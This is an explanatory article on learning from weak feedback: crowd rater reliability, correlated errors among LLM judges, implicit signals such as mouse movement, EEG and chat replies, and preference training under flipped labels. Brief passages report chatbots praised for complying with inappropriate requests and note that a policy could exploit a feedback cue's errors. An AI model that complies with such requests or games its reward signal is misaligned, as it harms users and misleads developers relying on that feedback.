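Very different crowds can have the same quality, q. If every rater is right 55% of the time, q is 0.1², or 0.01. If 1% of raters are always right and the other 99% guess, q is also 0.01.

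If the developer knows who the experts are, the two crowds need about the same number of labels. The uniform crowd needs about 270 per question for 95% reliability. In the mixed crowd, the developer can ignore the guessers and will make a mistake only if no expert answers the question and a coin toss then gives the wrong answer. With n labels, the chance of this is ½ × 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% at 230 labels.

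Majority voting does far worse in the mixed crowd because it gives everyone the same weight. Only two or three of 230 labels come from experts, while luck typically shifts the number of correct guesses by seven or eight, so the majority is right only about 56% of the time. Because the crowd's average accuracy is 50.5%, majority voting needs about 27,000 labels to be right 95% of the time, 100 times as many as in the uniform crowd.

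### Finding good raters without an answer key

Raters' agreement with one another can reveal how accurate they are. In *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing* (2016), Bonald and Combes write a rater's reliability as θ = 2p − 1. For two raters with independent errors, the share of questions on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree is θ₁θ₂ on average. That is one equation with two unknowns, so two raters are not enough. A third rater provides two more products. If C₁₂ stands for θ₁θ₂, and so on, then

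θ₁² = C₁₂ × C₁₃ / C₂₃

Suppose raters 1 and 2 agree on 74% of questions, raters 1 and 3 on 66%, and raters 2 and 3 on 62%. The products θ₁θ₂, θ₁θ₃ and θ₂θ₃ are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so θ₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64 and θ₁ = 0.8. Rater 1 is therefore right 90% of the time, and the same calculation gives 80% for rater 2 and 70% for rater 3.

Judging near-chance raters by how often they agree takes a lot of data. Two raters with 55% accuracy agree on 50.5% of questions, and distinguishing that from 50% with 95% confidence takes about 27,000 shared questions. Bonald and Combes prove that the number of questions needed grows with the inverse fourth power of the reliability of the raters available for comparison, so halving their reliability multiplies the number by 16.

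This effort would also be pointless in the uniform crowd, since everyone should get the same weight. The experts in the mixed crowd are easy to find because they always agree with each other, whereas two guessers have only about a one-in-a-million chance of agreeing on 20 questions in a row.

### Weighting answers and raters in turn

Karger and colleagues developed an algorithm that estimates the answers and the raters' reliability together. Each question goes to ℓ randomly chosen raters, and each rater answers r questions with +1 or −1.

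1. The algorithm starts by giving each rater a random weight for each of her questions, with an average of 1.
2. For each question, it adds up the raters' answers, multiplied by their weights. A large positive total suggests that the right answer is +1. It computes a separate total for each rater, which leaves out her own answer.
3. It then updates each rater's weights by multiplying her answers by the totals for the same questions and adding up the results. The weight for a given question uses only her other questions.
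4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 several times.
5. For each question, it adds up all the weighted answers and takes the sign of the total as the final answer.

For example, suppose the other raters' totals on two questions are +3 and −2. A rater who answered +1 and −1 agrees with both and gets a weight of 3 + 2 = 5. If she had answered +1 to both, her weight would be 3 − 2 = 1. A rater who usually disagrees with the others gets a negative weight, so the algorithm reverses her answers. Step 2 leaves out each rater's own answer so that it doesn't count as evidence of her reliability.

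Stopping after one round gives roughly the same result as majority voting. Later rounds improve on it by giving more weight to raters who agree with other highly weighted raters.

### When reliability can be learned

The later rounds help only if

(ℓ − 1)(r − 1)q² > 1

Karger and colleagues found that below this threshold, the error increased with every round, so it was better to stop after the first round and accept a majority vote. Other methods of estimating reliability behaved similarly.

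The threshold is the point at which the pattern produced by reliable raters becomes stronger than the noise. In a table with a row for each question and a column for each rater, reliable raters' columns resemble one another. The strength of that pattern is about √(ℓrq), while random answers produce accidental patterns with a strength of around (ℓr)^¼, so the real pattern is stronger when ℓrq² is greater than 1. Otherwise the algorithm counts chance agreement as evidence of skill, and each round compounds the error.

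With q = 0.01, the product (ℓ − 1)(r − 1) must exceed 10,000. If each question gets 230 labels, each rater must answer at least 45 questions. If each rater answers only 10 questions, each question needs more than 1,100 labels. If every label comes from a different person, no number of labels is enough, because no rater's answers to different questions can be compared.

Crossing the threshold doesn't guarantee high accuracy. At this quality, the proof guarantees an error below 5% only with about 11,800 labels per question, although in the mixed crowd, knowing which raters are experts would reduce that to 230. The proof is a better guide to how the required number of labels grows as quality falls than to the actual number required.

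Karger and colleagues also tested their method on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for pay. They asked 28 people which of two colours was closer to a third, for 50 sets of colours. The crowd's quality was about 0.175, the same as if everyone were 71% accurate. The threshold formula predicted that the algorithm would overtake majority voting at about five labels per question, but this happened at around eight. In a separate test with 210 responses to each of ten such questions, the majority was right every time, so errors largely cancelled on this simple perceptual task, but these raters were far better than chance.

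An entrance test made of questions with known answers can greatly improve some crowds. If passing required answering ten yes-or-no questions correctly, all the experts in the mixed crowd would pass, but only one in 1,024 guessers would. Among those who passed, q would be about 0.91. The test would not improve the uniform crowd, because the people who passed would be no more accurate than those who failed.

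### A good crowd and its mirror image

If every rater were always wrong, they would agree perfectly, q would be 1, and the data would look exactly like data from perfect raters. More generally, replacing each question's correct answer with its opposite and each rater's accuracy p with 1 − p leaves the probability of every possible set of answers unchanged, so no method can distinguish the two cases by collecting more labels.

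Karger and colleagues therefore assume that raters are right more often than wrong on average. They note that a developer can guarantee this by defining the right answer as whatever most of the crowd would say. In reward learning, that definition would make a false but convincing answer correct if most raters preferred it.

A better solution is to use a few questions with known answers. If the algorithm's answers are either 95% right or 95% wrong, checking three of them and going with the majority will identify which case holds more than 99% of the time. This takes much less testing than checking each weak rater individually, because one test shows whether the crowd's combined answers are mostly right or mostly wrong.

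It can also be hard to tell which raters to trust when the informative ones disagree. Bonald and Combes analyze a crowd with two pairs of informative raters, in which the members of each pair tend to agree with each other and disagree with the other pair. Everyone else is only slightly better than chance. Only these weaker raters' answers show which pair is right, so the closer they are to chance, the more questions it takes to find out.

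### What adaptive assignment gains

Karger and colleagues prove that, for the least favourable crowd, deciding where to send each question after seeing earlier answers reduces the number of labels needed by at most a constant factor. This holds if all questions are equally hard and the developer can't choose to rehire good raters.

Some crowds allow larger reductions in the number of labels. In the mixed crowd, a developer could give a large batch of questions to one new rater after another until two of them agree on every answer. This takes slightly more than 200 labels per question on average and leaves almost no errors. This method fails in the uniform crowd, where no two raters would agree on every answer in a large batch.

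The savings are also larger when questions differ in difficulty. Khetan and Oh measure a question's clarity in *Achieving Budget-optimality with Adaptive Schemes in Crowdsourcing* (2016). Clarity is 1 if raters who make no mistakes would all give the same answer, and 0 if they would split evenly. A developer who fixes the number of labels in advance doesn't know which questions are least clear, so every question must get as many labels as the least clear ones need. In each round, the adaptive method settles the questions whose weighted totals are already large, then sends the rest to more raters.

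In one simulation, 30% of raters were perfect and the rest guessed, and equal numbers of questions had a clarity of 1, 1/4 and 1/16. Reducing the error to 0.2% took 360 labels per question with fixed assignment and about 180 with adaptive assignment. The theory predicts that fixed assignment needs nearly five times as many labels as adaptive assignment if three quarters of the questions are perfectly clear and the rest are split between the other two types. However, the adaptive method uses most of its labels on questions that divide raters, including any where they have all overlooked an important difference.

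### Correlated errors put a ceiling on the crowd

So far, the errors have been independent. Suppose instead that any two raters' errors have a correlation of ρ. If a single vote has variance V, the average of n votes has variance

V × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

The average of k independent votes has variance V/k. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

k = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

As the number of raters grows, the equivalent number of independent votes approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it, where ρ is the correlation between raters' errors. With a correlation of 0.1, ten raters are equivalent to 5.3 independent votes, 100 to 9.2, and 1,000 to 9.9. If each rater is right 55% of the time, even an unlimited number is equivalent to about ten independent votes, whose majority is right roughly 62% of the time. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen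 and Winkler, 1985) describes a similar limit for numerical estimates with correlated errors.

This ceiling is especially restrictive near chance, where a reliable majority needs many votes. Getting the equivalent of 270 independent votes requires a correlation below 0.004. Raters who are 51% accurate need about 6,800, which requires a correlation below 0.00015. A correlation too small to matter among good raters can therefore prevent weak ones from reaching 95% reliability.

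The 62% figure assumes that the share of raters who are right varies smoothly from question to question. Other patterns with the same average accuracy and nearly the same correlation give very different results:

| How often raters are right | Average accuracy | Correlation | Accuracy of an unlimited majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varies smoothly around 55% | 55% | 0.10 | 62% |
| 60% on 91 questions in 100, 5.5% on the other 9 | 55% | 0.10 | 91% |
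| 96% on 13 questions in 100, 49% on the other 87 | 55% | 0.10 | 13% |

In the last row, the majority is far less accurate than a single rater, because raters lean slightly towards the wrong answer on 87 questions. The effective number of votes measures how much averaging reduces noise, but predicting the majority's accuracy also requires knowing how errors are distributed across the questions.

### Nine judges, two votes

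Many developers now use language models as raters, often several at once in the hope that their errors will cancel. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven families. In the main task, each model judged 1,000 pairs of statements, deciding whether the first statement implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the one that 100 people chose most often.

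The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the nine-model panel was equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. Adding similar models could raise that only to about 2.6. The panel was 72.0% accurate, compared with 71.8% for its best member and a predicted 94% for independent judges with the same individual error rates. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would produce fewer than one such item. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

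Kohli found much the same on RewardBench, a test in which models choose the better of two answers and the right choice is known. The nine judges were worth 1.99 votes there, and the panel's accuracy was 92.7%, below its best member's 95.5%. These results suggest that the pattern is not only due to models interpreting ambiguous items differently from most people.

People seem to make more independent errors, though the evidence is weaker. Kohli estimates that ten human labels are equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.08 to 0.16 between their errors. The human majority defines the right answer in this comparison, so a mistake that most people share doesn't count as an error.

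Larger panels don't solve the problem. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) counted errors in the same way and found that 32 models provided only 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes. Other measures gave higher figures. For example, the panel matched the full spread of human answers as well as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people would, depending on the task.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) studies weaker judges, which are closer to the near-chance case. Its panel of ten judges consisted of five small open models, each given two different prompts. On 400 RewardBench pairs, the judges were 63% accurate on average. Ten independent judges of that accuracy would reach about 79% by majority vote. The actual majority reached about 67%, counting ties as half right, which is close to the 69% expected from three independent votes. The measured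 correlation of 0.18 between judges implies that their ten votes were equivalent to 3.75 independent ones.

Newer and stronger models shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from different companies, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three counted as only 1.4 effective votes. Their majority was still right 93.3% of the time because each model was highly accurate. A panel of eleven strong and weak models had 3.8 effective votes but was only 91.5% accurate, so maximizing effective votes can lower accuracy.

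A moderately varied panel may combine the benefits of individual accuracy and diversity. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced up to two models in each. This increased a related measure of diversity by 25% to 56% and accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The models they removed were among the most accurate individually but made much the same mistakes as others on the panel.

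Even a single automatic checker can make correlated errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the checker's failures on eight attempts at the same question had a correlation of 0.53. At that correlation, eight errors average out only about as well as 1.7 independent ones, although some of the correlation may come from differences in difficulty between questions.

### When shared mistakes look like skill

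Estimating each judge's reliability did little to help the nine-model panel. Kohli tried the standard Dawid-Skene method (1979), which estimates judges' error rates from how much they agree with each other. It lowered accuracy on the main task from 72.0% to 70.7%. On the task where it helped most, it closed only about a tenth of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

Methods based on agreement can fail badly when raters share the same errors. Suppose the 1% of reliable raters in the mixed crowd are replaced by people like Ben, who always choose the longer answer. They also agree with one another on every question, while everyone else guesses. If the longer answer is equally likely to be on the left or the right, the data have the same statistical pattern as before. The algorithm would identify Ben's group as experts and rate longer answers as better. If a crowd contained 1% real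 experts and 2% people like Ben, the algorithm's results would tend to match the larger group's choices.

Majority voting is less vulnerable here because it gives Ben's group no extra weight. Weighting reduces the number of labels needed from the mixed crowd from 27,000 to a few hundred, but it is safe only if the raters who agree most are also right.

Researchers can use examples with known answers to test whether judges' errors cancel out. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of these to measure judges' accuracy, find the mistakes the judges share and choose a voting method. They used 100 such examples to choose a method for each of eight collections of factual claims, and the choice was a plain majority vote every time.

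## How much do mouse movements, gaze, brain signals and chat replies reveal?

*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez et al., 2026) cites an estimate that only 1% to 3% of chatbot users press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. But nearly all users read some parts of an answer more closely than others, and many type a reply. These implicit cues cost almost nothing to collect, so they could be useful even if each one carries very little information. Some are well above chance, but their errors are largely systematic, and a developer usually needs explicit labels to find out what the cues mean.

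### What mouse movements and gaze add

To build the IFLLM data set, Chang and colleagues paid 59 workers to question chatbots about Wikipedia topics they had probably heard of but did not know well. In 695 tasks, workers saw answers from two models side by side and chose the one they preferred. About ten times a second, the website recorded each worker's mouse position and used her webcam to estimate where on the screen she was looking.

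The researchers then tried to predict her choice. Models trained on only the question and the two answers were right about 55% of the time. Large language models without such training did no better, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 scoring 53% and Gemma 4 31B scoring 55%. All the answers came from capable chatbots and rarely contained mistakes that a newcomer to the topic would notice, so the text was little help in predicting her choice.

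Adding the recordings raised accuracy to 64%. The predictor was a random forest, which averages many simple decision trees. Its most useful features included how long the worker spent on each answer and how far she read, since people tend to finish an answer they like. If workers chose the left and right answers equally often, 55% accuracy means at least 0.007 bits per comparison and 64% means at least 0.057, nearly eight times as much. The true values could be higher because this calculation leaves out differences in confidence. Over the whole data set, 64% accuracy comes to about 40 bits, as much as 40 perfect labels would provide.

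The 64% is probably too high, because the test comparisons helped to choose the features. The researchers first trained a forest on all 695 comparisons and kept the 50 features it relied on most. They then split the same comparisons into five parts and tested on each part after training on the other four. A useless yes-or-no feature would agree with about half of the 695 choices, give or take two percentage points, but the luckiest of a hundred such features would agree with about 55%. Some of that chance agreement is in the test data, so it raises the measured accuracy. Without feature selection, the forest reached 61%, which is the safer figure. It implies at least 0.035 bits per comparison, or about 24 bits in total.

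Even such weak cues could be useful at scale. If 2 users in 100 press a rating button and each press provides a full bit, 100 conversations yield 2 bits. Cues that provide 0.035 bits from every user would yield 3.5 bits. But most chatbots show one answer at a time, and in IFLLM's single-answer tasks, the recordings explained only about 5% of the variation in workers' five-point ratings.

The forest needed hundreds of explicit preferences to learn what the cues meant, so it would save labelling only if it also worked for new users. At best, it reproduces a person's stated choices, including the mistaken ones.

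### A less accurate predictor that trained better models

Chang and colleagues used the predicted preferences to train eight small language models with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones without a separate reward model. GPT-4.1 mini then scored each model's answers to 300 questions from 1 to 10, with and without DPO.

| Source of the preferences | Accuracy | Average gain in score |
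|---|---|---|
| Text only | 55% | 0.12 |
| 50 selected features | 64% | 0.19 |
| Selected features without gaze | 63% | 0.35 |
| Selected features without mouse | 61% | 0.11 |
| Workers' own choices | – | 0.11 |

Each gain has a standard error of about 0.05, so only the version without gaze is clearly better than text alone, although it was slightly less accurate than the version with gaze. The researchers suspect that the version with gaze fitted noise in the webcam data, which made the trained models worse at long answers. The mouse is especially informative for long answers because people have to scroll through them, so the pointer follows their reading. With a short answer, the pointer may be far from the text they are looking at.

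The last row is more surprising. The methods in all the other rows predict the workers' choices, yet training on those choices helped less than training on predictions that were wrong 37% of the time. The training loss may partly explain this. The predictions came with confidence levels, so the researchers could use a version of DPO that corrects for wrong labels and gives more weight to confident ones. The workers' choices had none, so the researchers used ordinary DPO. Because both the labels and the loss differed, the comparison doesn't show that mouse movements are better feedback than a direct answer.

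### Detecting a noticed mistake in the brain

Brain signals are closer to an explicit judgment of right or wrong. An electroencephalogram (EEG) measures the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. When a person sees a mistake, the signal typically dips shortly afterwards, whether or not she means to react. Researchers call this response an error-related potential.

Xu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback*, recorded people as they watched a program play simple games, with one move every 1.5 seconds. A decoder then classified each move:

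1. It filtered the recording to remove very slow and very fast activity, and cut out a stretch of 0.8 seconds for each move.
2. It compared this stretch with the average response to right moves and the average response to wrong ones, including how the signals at different electrodes varied together.
3. A regression model, trained on moves already known to be right or wrong, turned the result into a score. Scores past a set threshold counted as errors.

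In a maze game, the decoder recognized 73% of wrong moves and 70% of right ones on average across 12 people, which gives a Youden's index of 0.43. If half the moves are wrong, each reading carries about 0.14 bits, roughly 19 times as much as a label from a 55% rater. If only a fifth are wrong, it carries 0.09 bits. For one person, the decoder recognized 80% of wrong moves and 85% of right ones, which gives 0.33 bits per move if half the moves are wrong. For another, it recognized only 60% and 56%, which gives 0.02 bits under the same assumption.

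Xu and colleagues also asked online participants to judge a program's moves in a maze by pressing one key for right moves and another for wrong ones. At the same pace, participants correctly marked 74% of right moves but only 53% of wrong ones, even after the researchers excluded anyone who responded to fewer than half the moves. The comparison suggests brain signals can be more accurate than key presses under time pressure. But the two groups were different people in different settings, and most online participants thought they would need at least 1.5 to 3 seconds per move to label everything correctly.

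A decoder trained on one game can work on another. The researchers measured this as the chance that the decoder gives a randomly chosen wrong move a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one. In the maze, that chance was 89% for a decoder trained on the maze, 81% for one trained on a game of catching a falling egg, and 69% for one trained on a simple cursor game. A developer could therefore calibrate a decoder on a task with known answers and then use it where the answers are unknown, with some loss of accuracy.

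The person still has to notice the mistake. Recognition was 77% when the player wrongly moved to a new square and 72% when it wrongly stayed put, perhaps because a wrong action is easier to notice than a failure to act.

When Xu and colleagues added a reward based on these readings to the game's own reward, the program learned about 2.25 times as fast. They collected readings on just 20 recorded games before training began, and used them to estimate a reward for every move. They reduced the weight of this reward as training went on, so decoding errors could misdirect the early stages but had less influence on the final behaviour.

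### Brain signals as a robot's reward

A decoder's output can also go straight into the reward. Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, calculate the reward at each step as

total reward = task reward + α × (0.5 − p)

where p is the decoder's estimate of the probability that the observer perceived an error, and α sets the weight of the brain signal. A completely uncertain reading, p = 0.5, adds nothing. With α at 0.3, a reading of 0.9 lowers the reward by 0.12. The robot therefore gets feedback throughout the task, whereas the task reward covers only success and collisions.

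They tested this on a simulated robot arm that had to move an object past obstacles:

| Weight of the brain signal (α) | Success rate (mean ± spread) |
|---|---|
| No signal | 0.22 ± 0.38 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 ± 0.43 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 ± 0.43 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 ± 0.45 |
| 0.4 | 0.26 ± 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 ± 0.32 |

On average, a moderate weight helped and the highest weight did harm. The researchers think that a high weight amplifies decoding errors and makes the arm too cautious. But the results vary almost as much as rates between 0 and 1 can, so most must have been close to complete success or complete failure. With this much variation, it would take about 60 independent runs per setting for the difference between 0.22 and 0.37 to reach two standard errors.

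*Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Kim, Shin and Lee, 2025), an earlier study with a similar simulated task, found a larger benefit. Its decoders were typically 70% to 90% accurate, though a few were only slightly better than chance. Late in training, the arm never succeeded with the task reward alone. Its success rate was 0.39 with the brain signal added and 0.54 with a detailed, hand-designed reward. The highest weight tested, 0.7, worked best here, so the ideal weight evidently depends on the task and set-up.

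Both studies replayed EEG recordings from an older experiment, in which 12 people had watched a robot, rather than recording anyone watching the simulated arm. A replayed recording can act as feedback only if it matches what the arm has just done, and neither paper explains how the researchers matched them. If they played the recordings in a fixed order whatever the arm did, the signal would carry no information about its actions. If they chose error recordings whenever the arm broke some rule, the experiment would test how well learning tolerates decoding errors, but the information about mistakes would come from the rule. Training with the same recordings in shuffled order would show how much of the gain depends on matching them to the arm's actions.

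### What people type next

Chatbot users often thank the model, correct it or ask again. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied such replies in two large collections of conversations, LMSYS, which comes from Chatbot Arena, and WildChat, which comes from people who used a free chatbot for everyday tasks. In the 108 conversations the researchers labelled by hand, feedback was common, especially in later turns, and most of it was negative.

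Extracting this feedback automatically adds more error. GPT-4o mini found only 36% of the replies that contained feedback, and 39% of the replies it flagged contained none.

Users also sometimes praise behavior the developer doesn't want. Requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic on average than randomly chosen ones. When the researchers read examples, they found users praising the model for complying with inappropriate requests that a developer might want it to refuse, and sometimes encouraging it to go further.

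Liu and colleagues tried several ways of learning from these conversations. One used praise and complaints as labels to train a model to produce more answers like the ones users praised and fewer like the ones they complained about. They also trained the model to imitate new answers written by GPT-4o mini, which sometimes saw only the original request and sometimes also saw the first answer and the user's complaint. The table shows the scores of two older models, Vicuna 7B and Mistral 7B, after training on WildChat conversations. MT-Bench has 80 fairly short two-part questions, while WildBench has longer and more complex requests from real users.

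| Training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1 | 3.1 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Praise and complaints as labels | 6.2 | 5.1 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.2 | 6.0 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that led to complaints | 6.4 | 5.8 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers that use the complaint | 6.9 | 6.3 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

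Using the complaint gave the best results on the short questions but did worse than ignoring it on the complex ones. With LMSYS conversations, it raised Vicuna's MT-Bench score slightly, didn't improve Mistral's, and again lowered both models' WildBench scores. Most of Mistral's improvement came from imitating a stronger model, which requires no user feedback. Focusing on requests that had led to complaints didn't improve either model's WildBench score.

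A written complaint can carry far more than one bit, but it may not have helped more because many complaints seem to add a new wish instead of identifying a fault. For example, a user who asks for a plot and then for axis labels wants labels on that plot, but her request doesn't show that every plot should have them. For the LMSYS conversations, the researchers used a reward model to compare answers written with and without the complaint. When the reward model was given the complaint, the two did about equally well. When it was given only the original request, the answers written with the complaint won just 19% of the time. Liu and colleagues suggest that training on complaints that add new wishes teaches a model to guess at unstated ones, which may make it follow clear and detailed instructions less closely.

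Researchers have had little data for testing such explanations. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) points out that few open data sets of user conversations exist, because the field has lacked an effective method for learning from them.

### An answer nobody copied

It is hard to interpret the absence of a click, copy or share. Someone who copies an answer probably found it useful, but someone who doesn't may have disliked it or may have been satisfied and moved on. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) identifies two problems with this kind of data. It contains no definite negative examples, and some kinds of answer prompt people to act much more often than others, which is a form of selection bias.

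Suppose half of the answers to factual questions are good, as are half of the answers in casual conversation, and people copy only good answers. They copy 50% of the good factual answers but 5% of the good conversational ones. A learner that treats every uncopied answer as bad will calculate a 25% approval rate for factual answers and 2.5% for conversational ones. It will rate factual answers ten times as highly, although the two kinds are equally good.

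A learner that knows the copying rates can work out how much a missing copy counts against an answer. An uncopied factual answer has a one-in-three chance of being good, so the missing copy is some evidence against it. An uncopied conversational answer has a 49% chance, so the missing copy is almost no evidence. Copies in conversation can still be informative because, like the passes of a very strict checker, they are rare but reliable. Guessing from them whether an answer was good would be right only 52.5% of the time, but they would yield 0.025 bits per answer, about 14 times as much as a symmetric label of the same accuracy.

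In practice, nobody knows the copying rates. ImplicitRM, the method that Wang and colleagues propose, estimates them along with the rewards:

1. One part of the model estimates how likely it is that the user liked an answer. Another part estimates how likely she is to act on an answer she likes.
2. A copied answer counts as liked. For an uncopied answer, the two estimates give the probability that she liked it anyway.
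3. The model trains on these probabilities in place of yes-or-no labels, then updates both estimates and repeats the process.

The researchers prove that this gives an unbiased training objective if the probabilities in step 2 are correct. That is a strong condition, because the data show only how often people copy. A 25% copying rate could mean that people like half the answers and copy half of those, or that they like a quarter and copy them all. As with reward and attention in Xing's model, separating how often people like an answer from how often they copy one they like requires a further assumption.

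The method did well in tests on three collections of rated answers. On UltraFeedback, for example, the reward model explained 52% of the variation in true preferences, compared with 48% for the best alternative and 15% for a learner that treated uncopied answers as bad. But the copying was simulated. The researchers took explicit ratings, hid some of the positive ones according to a rule, and never let a simulated user copy a bad answer. Real users sometimes click by mistake, and the researchers leave that problem to future work.

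### Working out what an unlabelled cue means

A copy has a fairly obvious meaning, and an EEG decoder can learn from moves known to be wrong. A smart speaker that has to discover how a particular person shows annoyance has neither advantage. Interaction-grounded learning tries to infer the meaning of such cues from experience alone. In each round of the setup described in *Interaction-Grounded Learning* (Xie, Langford and colleagues, 2021), the learner sees a situation and acts. The action earns a reward of 0 or 1, but the learner observes only some feedback, never the reward itself.

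The learner searches for two things together: a decoder, which turns feedback into an estimated reward, and a policy, which chooses actions. It looks for the pair that makes its policy's decoded reward exceed that of random actions by as much as possible. Xie and colleagues prove that this difference equals

(policy's true success rate − random success rate) × J

where J is the decoder's average output when the true reward is 1 minus its average output when the true reward is 0. For a decoder that outputs only 0 or 1, this is Youden's index. As long as J is positive, a better policy always gets a higher decoded reward, even if the decoder is often wrong. Their bound on the number of rounds needed grows roughly as 1/J², so weak cues carry the familiar inverse-square cost.

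The learner could also get the meaning of the feedback backwards. Suppose one of ten possible actions is right, so random actions succeed 10% of the time. A perfect policy with the right decoder scores (1 − 0.1) × J, or 0.9 × J. A policy that always fails, combined with the reversed decoder, scores (0 − 0.1) × (−J), or 0.1 × J, so the correct pair scores nine times as high. With only two possible actions, such as a choice between two answers, random actions succeed half the time and both pairs score 0.5 × J, so the learner can't tell success from failure.

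The guarantee requires a higher J than this comparison suggests, because it must hold even if some wrong-way decoder is perfectly reliable. With ten actions, J must exceed 0.11, so a 55% accurate cue, with a J of 0.10, is slightly too low. With a hundred actions, a J just above 0.01 is enough.

All this assumes that, once the reward is fixed, the feedback doesn't depend on the situation or the action, so the decoder's errors affect every policy alike. Mouse movements, brain signals and copying all seem to violate this independence assumption. Reading time depends on an answer's length, some mistakes produce clearer error-related potentials than others, and people copy some kinds of answer more readily. A policy could then exploit the cue's errors instead of improving its answers.

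*Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-inclusive Feedback* (2022) relaxes the assumption by letting the feedback depend on the action as well as the reward. Some assumption is still necessary, because if the feedback only repeated the situation and the action, the learner could not use the data to find a decoder that computed the right reward, even though one could exist.

Hu, Farnia and Leung (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Approach to Interaction-Grounded Learning*, measure independence in bits. The feedback should have zero mutual information with the situation and the action, given the reward. Their method looks for a decoder that comes close to this while keeping the decoded reward informative about the situation and the action. A decoder and its opposite can meet these goals equally well, so the researchers choose the one that gives random actions an average reward below one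 half.

The researchers tested the method on a guessing game. The learner sees a handwritten digit and guesses which it is, then receives a picture of a 1 if it was right or a 0 if it was wrong, without knowing what either picture means. After training on 60,000 random guesses, it identified 82% of new digits. The researchers then replaced about 10% of the feedback pictures with a letter, "t" for a right guess and "f" for a wrong one. Accuracy fell to 71% on average, with large differences between runs. The letters distinguish right from wrong guesses as well as the digits do, and far better than chance, so the learner apparently became less accurate just because it had two more symbols to interpret.

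## What happens to preference training as labels approach coin flips?

Researchers can measure how label errors affect training by flipping a chosen share of preference labels at random and training a model on the result. Most of these experiments find small performance losses when up to about 30% of labels are flipped, but few go beyond 40%, where labels come close to coin tosses.

### A slow decline, then a steep one

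Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, tested the whole range of flip rates. They used direct preference optimization (DPO) to improve the Reddit summaries and chat answers of T5-Large, a 770-million-parameter language model. A larger model supplied the correct label for every pair of answers, so the researchers knew the flip rate exactly. The larger model then compared answers from before and after training. A 50% win rate for the trained model means that training did not improve its answers.

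When fewer than 30% of the labels were flipped, flipping another ten percentage points of them lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped when 45% of the labels were flipped, but at 50% the win rate fell below one half. Labels at that rate are random, so they gave the model no consistent direction, but every update still changed its parameters, and undirected changes are likely to damage a working model.

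The inverse-square law predicts a curve of this shape, because n labels with flip rate f carry roughly as much information as (1 − 2f)² × n correct ones. The equivalent number of correct labels is 64% of n at 10% flips, 36% at 20%, 16% at 30%, 4% at 40% and 1% at 45%.

Losing most of a large preference set may do little harm, because the labels are redundant. Thousands of pairs contain much the same lessons, such as answering the question and staying polite. Suppose a model needs 1,000 correct labels to learn these lessons. A set of 160,000 labels is still equivalent to that many correct ones when 46% are flipped, but a set of 20,000 falls short once about 39% are flipped. With a larger set, the steep drop in performance therefore comes closer to 50% flips, and a model that does well at 40% may still fail at 45%.

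### Newer models, and labels replaced at random

Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on 20,000 preference pairs. On HH-RLHF, a collection of human judgments of chatbot answers published by Anthropic, DPO's win rate fell from 84.5% with the original labels to 79.6% with 40% of labels flipped. On UltraFeedback, it fell from 60.3% to 55.5%. These win rates are against a fixed reference answer, and the main results don't include the model before preference training, so the drop of about five points could be a small or a large part of the gain from training on the original labels.

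Other experiments replace labels at random instead of flipping them. A random binary label is right half the time, so replacing 50% of the labels flips only 25%. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama 3.1 8B reward model on HelpSteer2, whose labels show how much better one answer is on a seven-level scale. They replaced some labels with random draws from all seven levels. Three levels favour each answer and one is a tie, so the replacements favour neither answer on average. The second column shows the flip rate that would leave the same surplus of right labels over wrong ones. RM-Bench, like RewardBench, tests whether a model picks the better answer.

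| Labels replaced | Equivalent flip rate | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 12.5% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 25% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 37.5% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 50% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

The small differences may be random variation. When the researchers instead shifted labels by one level, which changes a preference's strength but never reverses it, RewardBench scores varied between 80.8% and 84.6% with no consistent trend. The larger losses are clearer, but the reward model kept more than half of its advantage over chance on both tests even with three quarters of the labels replaced.

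### Accuracy can survive while score gaps shrink

Uncorrected label flips pull a reward model's scores closer together. When 30% of labels are flipped, a true gap of 1 shrinks to 0.37. The ranking is still right, so a test that counts correct rankings shows no change.

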